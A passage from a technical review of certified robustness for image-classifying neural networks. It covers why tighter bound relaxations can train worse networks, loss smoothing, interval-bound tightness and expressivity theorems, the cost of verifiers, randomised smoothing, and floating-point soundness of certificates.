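With a perfect optimiser, training with a tighter relaxation would never give lower verified accuracy. If relaxation A is at least as tight as relaxation B on every network, then A certifies at least as many images as B on the best weights for B, so the best weights for A are at least as good. This argument applies to hBox, which is provably tighter than intervals. The interval-trained network in the table also has a verified accuracy of 86.8% under hBox, so better weights existed than the ones hBox training found, which reached 83.7%. The argument does not apply to CROWN, which can be looser than intervals and verified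 only 12.4% of the images on the interval-trained network.

### Bounds that jump and bend

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the tighter bounds that make gradient descent harder. One is discontinuity, meaning a tiny change in the weights can make a bound jump.

Take a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where training can adjust w. For w between −1 and 1, the neuron is unstable and the smallest output is 1. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by either v ≥ 0 or v ≥ z, where z is its input and v its output, and picks whichever line leaves the smaller area between itself and the ReLU. When w is negative or zero, it picks v ≥ 0 and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w is positive, it picks v ≥ z and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, which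 doesn't reflect this jump, so a small step can make the bound much worse. Interval bounds give 1 for every w in this range, which is exact here.

The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated a bound is as a function of the weights. If we shift the first layer's weights along a straight line, an interval bound changes piecewise linearly. Linear relaxations such as CROWN and DeepZ use an upper line with slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the limits on a neuron's input and both depend on the weights. Later layers multiply and add these fractions, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. For a fully connected network with five layers of 400 neurons, the worst-case degree is 2 × 3³ × 400⁴, more than a trillion. The actual degree may be far lower, but such functions can have many local minima in which training gets stuck.

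Of the five relaxations, only intervals are both continuous and insensitive. DeepZ is continuous but sensitive, hBox is insensitive but discontinuous, and both versions of CROWN are discontinuous and sensitive. This fits the results, but five relaxations are too few to separate the effects of these two properties from the effects of their other differences. The team also tried to repair the relaxations, but none of the repaired versions beat intervals. For example, making one version of CROWN continuous also made it much looser, and training with it gave worse results than before.

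### Smoothing the loss

A better test is to keep the relaxation and remove the jumps. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the weights θ with its average over random changes to them:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + z), where each entry of z is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

They prove that this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable if the original loss does not grow too fast. In the one-neuron example, the sudden drop becomes a slope that gradient descent can follow. On a small network, smoothing with σ = 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum from the CROWN loss, but a value ten times larger made the loss almost flat.

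Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so they estimate its gradient in two ways. The first, PGPE, evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and moves towards the changes that give a lower loss, without using the gradient of the original loss. With 256 evaluations per step, some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs, even though the network, CNN3, had only 5,000 to 7,000 weights. The table gives the verified accuracy of CNN3 trained with PGPE, measured with a complete verifier.

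| Dataset and radius | Intervals, ordinary gradients | Intervals, smoothed | CROWN, ordinary gradients | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With ordinary gradients, interval training did best in every comparison, so the paradox is not just a result of certifying each network with a weak relaxation. With smoothing, CROWN did best in all four. This supports Jovanović and colleagues' explanation, but the reversal happened partly because smoothing made intervals worse in all four comparisons, probably because PGPE is a less efficient optimiser. Smoothing improved CROWN in three of the four. At the two larger radii, interval training with ordinary gradients still gave the best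 result overall. The smoothed runs also started from an adversarially trained network, which the ordinary runs did not, so smoothness was not the only difference.

The second method, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights. It only doubles the computation, but it is a less direct test, because averaging local slopes can still miss a jump. Balauca and colleagues used it on five-layer networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

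| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5, 281,000 weights | Intervals | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| CNN5 | MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
| CNN5 | CROWN | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| CNN5 | CROWN, smoothed | 67.88% | 54.91% |
| Wider CNN5, 1.25 million weights | MTL-IBP | 70.60% | 56.36% |
| Wider CNN5 | CROWN, smoothed | 72.64% | 59.34% |

On CNN5, CROWN beat intervals by almost eight points of verified accuracy even without smoothing, so the paradox of looser bounds training better networks did not appear. Smoothing added 1.75 points, which put CROWN ahead of a carefully tuned MTL-IBP, and its lead was larger on the wider network. Smoothed CROWN also led on TinyImageNet at 1/255, with 19.73% against 18.07%.

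At 8/255, however, smoothed CROWN verified only 25.25% on CNN5, compared with 29.12% for plain intervals and 29.62% for MTL-IBP. Starting from interval-trained weights raised it to 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii require stronger constraints on the weights than CROWN imposes, and acknowledge that discontinuity and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the paradox. CNN7, the architecture behind most of the best results, has about 17 million weights and was too large to train with CROWN, so nobody knows whether the gains would carry over to it.

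### What interval training does to the weights

The constraints that interval training imposes are easier to see from the weights themselves. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure how far a network's interval bounds are from exact. Their measure, propagation tightness, is the ratio

τ = width of the exact output range / width of the computed interval.

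It equals 1 when interval bounds are exact and approaches 0 as they become extremely loose. For a ReLU network, it is computed in a ball around each image small enough that no neuron changes sign, so the network is linear there.

In the two-neuron network with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the exact range of the margin over a small ball of radius ε around (0.5, 0) has width 4ε. The computed interval has width 8ε because interval bounds add the two opposite effects of x₂, which cancel in the network, so τ = 1/2.

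For a linear network with two layers, interval bounds are exact if and only if such cancellation never happens. This requires that, for each pair of input and output, the non-zero products of the weights along the paths between them all have the same sign. The restriction is severe. If the network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the signs of the d² overall effects of inputs on outputs can be chosen freely. With d = 10, that is 19 out of 100.

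Random weights are far from meeting this condition. In a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons, τ is about √(π/2n) at the start of training, or 0.056 for n = 500, and it shrinks exponentially with depth. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change τ, so Shi and colleagues' starting weights stop the intervals from exploding but do not make them more exact. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that interval training raises τ in linear networks, under technical conditions on how the exact and computed widths respond to the weights.

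They also measured τ in a four-layer ReLU network for CIFAR-10 after different kinds of training, taking the IBP-R accuracies from earlier work:

| Training | Radius | Tightness τ | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not measured |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Intervals | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
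| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not measured |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| Intervals | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls as bound tightness τ rises at both perturbation radii. At 2/255, verified accuracy falls too, so interval training makes the bounds much tighter than a branch-and-bound verifier needs. At 8/255, the two networks with the tightest bounds have the highest verified accuracy.

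These methods differ in more than tightness, but an experiment with SABR isolates tightness better by varying only the size of SABR's small box while training CNN7 at 2/255. As the box shrank, clean and verified accuracy both improved until τ fell below 0.5. Further tests showed that τ depends mainly on the size of the box rather than on the radius ε. SABR can therefore train a network for a large radius without constraining it as much as interval training would.

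Depth and width affect trained networks differently. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with intervals at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that the intervals could verify. This share peaked at seven layers and then declined, although deeper networks should be able to fit the data better. Beyond seven layers τ rose again, a sign that the training was constraining the weights more strongly. Widening CNN7 by up to 16 times kept improving the fit, with diminishing returns, but the gains on test images were small. Doubling the width raised SABR's verified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.84% to 63.28%.

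In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues extended the measurements to newer methods. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, verified accuracy rose consistently as τ fell, and the best networks had a τ close to zero. At the larger radii, τ was much higher and the pattern disappeared, with networks of similar tightness sometimes differing considerably in verified accuracy.

They also counted how many neurons an unaltered image activates, because the neurons that interval training switches off had seemed to be wasted capacity. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks had fewer active neurons than the interval-trained network but were more accurate. At radius 0.3, the same two methods kept more neurons active than interval training did. Sparse activity is therefore not harmful in itself. Accuracy seems to depend on whether training can keep neurons active when the task requires them,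 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 none of the certified methods managed to.

### What networks can express in principle

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that a network can be accurate and still have nearly exact interval bounds, which leaves open the possibility that better training could reduce the accuracy loss. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates f and whose interval bounds on every box in the set are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

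This is possible because different networks can compute the same function. Consider the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. We can write it as

ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x) or as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)).

For x in [−1, 1], interval bounds give [−1, 2] for the first form and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. The outer ReLU in the second form cuts off the excess. The general proof also relies on clipping. It divides f into thin horizontal slices and builds each from small bumps on a grid, clipped so that the interval error of a slice never exceeds the slice's height.

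The function f can itself be a trained network. The theorem therefore implies that for an adversarially trained CNN7, there is another network that gives the same labels on the test images, and interval bounds can verify this second network on every image where a perfect verifier could verify the original. So in principle, verifying with intervals need not reduce accuracy.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, labelled negative, positive and negative. They prove that no ReLU network of any size allows interval bounds to verify all three points at every radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbours. Such a network would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output would be zero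 at both −1 and 1. They show that whenever a network gives the same output at two points, the interval bounds for some box strictly between those points contain that output. Here that output is zero, so the bounds can't prove that the network is positive on that box.

The two theorems are compatible. For any fixed radius below 1, say 0.99, the first theorem guarantees a network that interval bounds can verify on all three points. The impossibility in the second theorem arises only because it requires verification at every radius up to the boundary, where the margin shrinks to zero and any error is too large. Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation of the accuracy gap in practice, which seems too strong, because the result would apply to image classifiers only if images of different classes were barely more than 2ε apart.

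Their other theorem concerns networks with a single hidden layer and holds at a fixed radius. The data are points spaced 2 apart on a line, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1, and the network must output exactly these labels. For any radius α up to 1, intervals cannot verify any such network if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points at α = 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can still be robust on these points, so the limitation comes from the interval proof, and deeper networks can avoid it.

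Researchers have also studied which functions a ReLU network can express so that a relaxation gives the exact range, with no error δ allowed. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader et al.) compares the common relaxations. For functions of one input, tighter relaxations are exact for a larger class of piecewise linear functions than intervals are, and they can allow exponentially more networks that express the same function. With several inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot be exact for some simple convex, increasing functions, however the network is built. Mao, Zhang and Vechev later showed that relaxing several neurons together can overcome this limitation if the network has a polynomial number of suitable extra neurons. A certificate needs only the correct sign of the margin, though, so inexact bounds do not by themselves imply a loss of accuracy.

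### Why existence is not enough

Baader and colleagues leave open how large the network in the approximation theorem must be and how to find it. Their own construction is far too large for images, since a grid with just two points for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph has 2³⁰⁷² points. Smaller networks may exist. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to almost all practical activation functions, but it also proves that no efficient method can construct the approximating networks in general. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out success on photographs.

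The experiments show that intervals cause part of the drop in accuracy at small radii. On CNN5 at 2/255, replacing intervals with CROWN raised clean accuracy by 10.5 points and verified accuracy by 7.8, with ordinary gradient descent in both cases. This part of the drop is specific to training with intervals over the whole ball, and MTL-IBP avoids most of it by giving the interval loss a small weight.

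Optimisation accounts for a smaller measured part of the accuracy loss. With the same network and relaxation, smoothing added 2.5 points of clean accuracy and 1.75 points of verified accuracy. At larger radii, the clearest evidence is the hBox result on MNIST, where training failed to find weights that were about three points better under the relaxation used in training.

The cause of the much larger loss at 8/255 is unknown. Tighter bounds, smoothing and weaker constraints on the weights have all failed to reduce it much. Perhaps no network of CNN7's size combines the clean accuracy of adversarial training with robustness that current verifiers can prove. Or such networks might exist, but gradient descent might not find them, or 50,000 training images might be too few to identify them. No theorem or experiment has so far distinguished between these possibilities.

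## What a certificate costs, how large a network it can cover and how far to trust it

Most of the extra computation in certified training happens once, before anyone uses the network, while a post-hoc verifier has to run again for each input.

### Paying once or paying for every input

A certificate covers only the ball around one input. Developers can estimate how often a network is robust by verifying a sample of test images once. With 1,000 images and a verified accuracy near 64%, the sampling error is about ±3 percentage points. A system that must certify every input it receives needs a new proof each time, so the time per proof matters much more.

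SDP-FO is the slowest of the main verifiers. Its time limit is three hours per instance, and each instance covers only one rival class. For all the labels, Wang and colleagues estimated a total of 5,400 GPU-hours, or 27 hours per image. On the same networks, their own verifier, β-CROWN, averaged between 5.6 and 49.6 seconds per image. The comparison somewhat favours β-CROWN, because its averages exclude images that the network misclassified or that PGD had already attacked successfully, and because many SDP-FO instances finished early. Even so, β-CROWN was roughly a thousand times faster.

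The table shows how long it would take to process 10,000 inputs one after another on a single graphics processor, at several measured speeds. The CNN7 rows are for networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained with MTL-IBP for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Verifier | Network | Time per input | Time for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, no search | CNN-B-Adv | 0.5 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| α,β-CROWN, 100-second limit | CNN7, MTL-IBP | 7.5 seconds | 21 hours |
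| β-CROWN | CNN-B-Adv | 32 seconds | 3.7 days |
| α,β-CROWN, 1,000-second limit | CNN7, MTL-IBP | 47 seconds | 5.5 days |
| SDP-FO | Convolutional networks | 27 hours | 31 years |

The processors differed, so only the large differences in time are informative. Interval bounds are faster to compute than any in the table. Gowal and colleagues trained a small network with interval bounds for one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images in 3.5 seconds, so bounding 10,000 images on that network should take less than a second.

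A network trained partly for verification can still be slow to verify. The MTL-IBP networks took longer per image than the adversarially trained CNN-B-Adv, partly because their CNN7 architecture is much larger and partly because MTL-IBP keeps the network accurate in a way that leaves the verifier more searching to do. On a CNN7 trained with plain interval training, the same verifier averaged 7.4 seconds per image under the same time limit.

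Verification can take longer than training. Kaulen and colleagues spent 237 hours searching for good MTL-IBP settings at this radius, training up to 300 networks, and 1,311 hours verifying the ten they selected. At 47 seconds per image, verification takes longer than the search after about 18,000 images. On TinyImageNet the search took much longer, at 1,577 hours, while verification averaged 37 seconds per image.

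### What long time limits buy

About 84% of those 1,311 hours went on running the verifier past the first 100 seconds on an image. When Kaulen and colleagues lowered the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the total fell to 208 hours for MTL-IBP, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give a factor of six to seven.

The verifier certified some additional images with the longer limit, but the settings on the Pareto front hardly changed. On TinyImageNet, the team needed a limit of 250 seconds to get the same front. They conclude that long limits are useful for reporting the highest possible verified accuracy, but not for finding out which training method is better.

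Kaulen and colleagues urge researchers to return to networks that take little computation to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. One reason they give is that the current practice could restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters.

Cheap verification would change which methods look best. The team retrained networks with settings from earlier papers and verified them with CROWN, without any search. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

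| Training | Clean accuracy | Verified with CROWN | Published verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 67.35% | 53.21% | 52.85% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 62.84% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 63.24% |

Without search, the interval-trained network has the highest verified accuracy of the three, although its clean accuracy is still 12 points lower. The comparison disadvantages SABR and MTL-IBP, because their developers chose these settings for use with a long search. At 8/255, where search adds less, CROWN came within about three points of the published results for all three methods.

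### Trying the cheap verifier first

Cascades reduce the cost without giving up the strong verifier. A cascade runs a fast verifier on every input and passes on only the inputs that it fails to certify. If the fast verifier takes time T₁ and certifies a share s of N inputs, and the slow one takes time T₂, the total is

N × (T₁ + (1 − s) T₂).

Any sound proof is enough, so the cascade certifies every input that at least one of its verifiers can certify.

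In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), Maleki, Adibi and colleagues tested a cascade of two verifiers on two small MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each, at radius 0.1. The cascade applied Wong and Kolter's linear verifier first, then ran the semidefinite verifier of Raghunathan and colleagues on the images the linear one failed to certify. The semidefinite verifier alone certified 88% of the images on each network and took 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor. The cascade also certified 88% on each network, but in less time. On the network whose training favoured semidefinite bounds, the linear verifier certified 42% of the images, and the cascade averaged 191 minutes per image. On the network trained with linear bounds, the linear verifier certified 82%, and the cascade averaged 59 minutes.

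These averages are exactly 329 minutes multiplied by the share of images left over. They therefore leave out the linear verifier's running time, and they may be too low because the remaining images are the harder ones and may take longer than average.

Maleki and colleagues also applied the idea within the semidefinite verifier. They first solved the programme without some of its constraints and restored them only if the proof failed. They also skipped steps that had barely improved the bound in preliminary tests. These changes reduced the averages to 111 and 35 minutes. A cascade can also certify more images than its strongest member. In another test, the semidefinite solver failed to converge on some images, and adding the linear verifier raised the certified share from 22% to 36%.

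The inputs that reach the last stage still account for most of the computing time. If faster methods settled 95% of 10,000 inputs, the 500 left for SDP-FO would take a year and a half at 27 hours each. Inputs that are not robust are especially wasteful, because they go through every stage without being verified. Wang and colleagues avoided many of these failures by running a PGD attack first and verifying only the images that survived it.

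### How large the verified networks are

The networks with good results on each route are small by current standards:

| Network | Usual training | Parameters | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A | Adversarial | about 200,000 | 6,244 |
| CNN-B | Adversarial | about 2 million | 16,634 |
| CNN7 | Certified | about 17 million | about 230,000 |

The figures are for the CIFAR-10 versions. Parameter counts exaggerate the size of CNN7 because one fully connected layer contains almost all of its weights. The number of ReLUs matters more for verification, and CNN7 has about 14 times as many as CNN-B. Researchers have also used CNN7 on TinyImageNet and on the 64 × 64 version of ImageNet.

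The two routes face different obstacles. Post-hoc verification is limited by a trade-off between scalability and tightness, as Li and colleagues describe it. Müller and colleagues found that 65.5% of neurons were unstable after adversarial training. At that rate, CNN7 would have about 150,000 unstable neurons, compared with about 8,000 at the rate measured after SABR training. Both rates rest on loose interval bounds, but the difference shows why the same verifier can handle the SABR-trained network and not the adversarially trained one.

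The bounds used in certified training would stay quick to compute on a larger network, but low accuracy on harder tasks is the obstacle. De Palma's best network classified only 28.62% of the images in the reduced ImageNet correctly, and widening CNN7 has so far brought little improvement on test images.

Certificates based on Lipschitz constants have reached much larger networks. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change, so that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. A network is then robust at an input if

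margin > L × ε.

In the two-neuron network with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), each layer can stretch its input by a factor of at most √2, so L = √2 × √2 = 2. The margin at the origin is 2.5, so the test proves robustness in every disc around the origin of radius less than 1.25, which is the exact answer. Li and colleagues note that such bounds are loose for ordinary networks but can be tight for networks trained to keep L small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that the most recent work applies these bounds to models with billions of parameters. Because this test uses the ℓ₂ norm, its results do not carry over to the ℓ∞ benchmarks.

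### Certifying by noise and vote

Randomised smoothing avoids the size limit by never analysing the inside of the network. It starts with any classifier f, adds random noise to the image, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. The class with the most votes becomes the answer. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the resulting smoothed classifier as

g(x) = the class y with the highest probability P(f(x + δ) = y),

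where each entry of the noise δ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy images that f receives. The vote shares therefore cannot change abruptly, however erratic f is. If the winning class has probability p > 1/2, no change with an ℓ₂ size below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

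Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from the votes and uses a lower bound that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. This makes the guarantee probabilistic. If each attempt has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, 10,000 attempts will produce at most ten on average, whereas a sound deterministic verifier produces none.

The number of votes limits the radius. If all 1,000 votes agree, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.23. If all 100,000 votes agree, the radius is 1.91. A hundred times as much computation increases the largest possible radius by only about 55%. Each vote requires a run of the network, so a certificate takes thousands of runs, but the bound does not loosen as the network gets deeper. In the survey by Li and colleagues, smoothing was the only family of methods that scaled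 to ImageNet.

Smoothing works only if f recognises noisy images, which an ordinary classifier does poorly. Developers can train f on noisy images or, in a variant called denoised smoothing, put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier:

f(x + δ) = classifier(denoise(x + δ)).

The best denoisers are diffusion models, which are generative networks trained to remove noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combined one for 256 × 256 images with BEiT-large, a pretrained ImageNet classifier. BEiT-large alone has an ordinary accuracy of 88.6% on clean images, about 60 points above De Palma's certified network, which worked on smaller images. The 88.6% doesn't measure the smoothed system's accuracy, ordinary or certified.

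The denoiser introduces its own errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that diffusion models misestimate the added noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand these errors significantly improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and set new records for ℓ₂ changes. However, this extra training sacrifices part of the method's original advantage, which was that the classifier needed no special training.

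Smoothing results cannot be ranked against the ℓ∞ results for CNN7 because they permit different changes to the image. An ℓ₂ ball contains a whole ℓ∞ box only if its radius reaches the box's corners, which are at distance ε√d for an image with d values. For CIFAR-10, this distance is 0.43 at ε = 2/255 and 1.74 at 8/255. For a 256 × 256 colour image, it is 1.74 at only 1/255. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1.74 would take about 27,000 votes, all for the same class. A smaller ℓ₂ ball leaves out part of the box but includes large changes to a few pixels that the box excludes. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f, so a developer has to deploy the whole voting procedure to benefit from it.

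### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Even a deterministic proof usually treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of digits. Murray points out that rounding affects both the network's own calculations and the verifier's.

Rounding errors alone can cause a verifier to issue a false certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network with tiny weights for which an existing program calculated a Lipschitz constant of zero. A constant of zero would mean that no change to the input could affect the output, but at some inputs the slightest change altered the label.

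Calculating with exact fractions removes errors of this kind from the verifier, but the network's own arithmetic still has rounding errors. Murray tested a verifier that used exact fractions on three ordinary networks, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For some certified inputs, he found a point within the certified radius that the network classified differently when it ran in standard 32-bit arithmetic. These inputs were extremely close to a decision boundary, though, and the radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. When he searched around normal test images at the usual ℓ₂ radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, he found no false certificates. Most images passed the test by far more than the rounding error. These results are reassuring for the three networks, but the verifier never checked that their rounding errors were small.

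In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a guarantee for a network computed in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, even when the guarantee comes from interval bounds. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible way to obtain guarantees that hold for the deployed network.

The annual verification competition had a related problem with counterexamples. To allow for rounding, earlier editions accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the limits. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy the limits exactly, then ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and checked the output.

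The organisers still allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output, because two correct programs can round differently. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns full points, but they do not use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so the rule makes borderline decisions reproducible but does not settle what is true in exact arithmetic.

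A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns ten, so a tool that guesses has to be right more than 93.75% of the time to gain anything. But the organisers do not check the proofs themselves, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and on the hardest problems perhaps no tool will. A clean record in the competition is therefore good evidence that a tool has no common bugs, but weaker evidence that it has no rare ones.

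### Whether simpler bounds are easier to trust

A short calculation is easier to check than a large program. The Lipschitz test compares a margin with a single product, and interval bounds need two matrix multiplications per layer. Branch and bound needs extra code to choose splits, adjust multipliers, discard impossible cases and sometimes add cutting planes. For some problems, α,β-CROWN also uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Szász and colleagues note that sophisticated solvers may contain shortcuts that break soundness.

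Murray's work makes a simple test more trustworthy by accounting for rounding error. Floating-point networks have no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. He therefore uses the Lipschitz constant L of the network in exact arithmetic and separately bounds how much rounding can change the outputs anywhere in the ball. The margin must exceed L × ε by enough to cover this bound. The method must also rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format, and ensure that rounding never makes L too small.

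The test takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray ran it on all 500,000 test cases of a physics dataset. Accounting for rounding reduced verified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measurements from a higher-precision run recovered most of the loss. Murray compared the test with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that accounts for floating-point execution on networks of this size. When ERAN's more elaborate bounds allowed for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, they lost most of their certificates on most of the networks. ERAN was also more than ten times slower.

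Murray verified the theory with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The results came from a separate Python certifier that has not been proved correct, so a coding error could still make a certificate false. The method handles only ℓ₂ changes and fully connected networks, and his experiments used networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

That last condition applies to simple bounds in general, since they prove little about networks that weren't trained for them. The advantage in trust is therefore mainly for networks produced by certified training, specifically those that simple bounds can verify without search. A network trained with a small interval weight loses much of this advantage, because many of its certificates depend on branch and bound.

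A separate checker could reduce this disadvantage. Any non-negative multipliers in β-CROWN give a valid bound, so the check would not depend on the program that found them being correct. The checker could recompute the bound for each case with careful rounding and confirm that the cases cover the whole ball. It could be a short program, but it might have to check hundreds of thousands of cases for a single problem.
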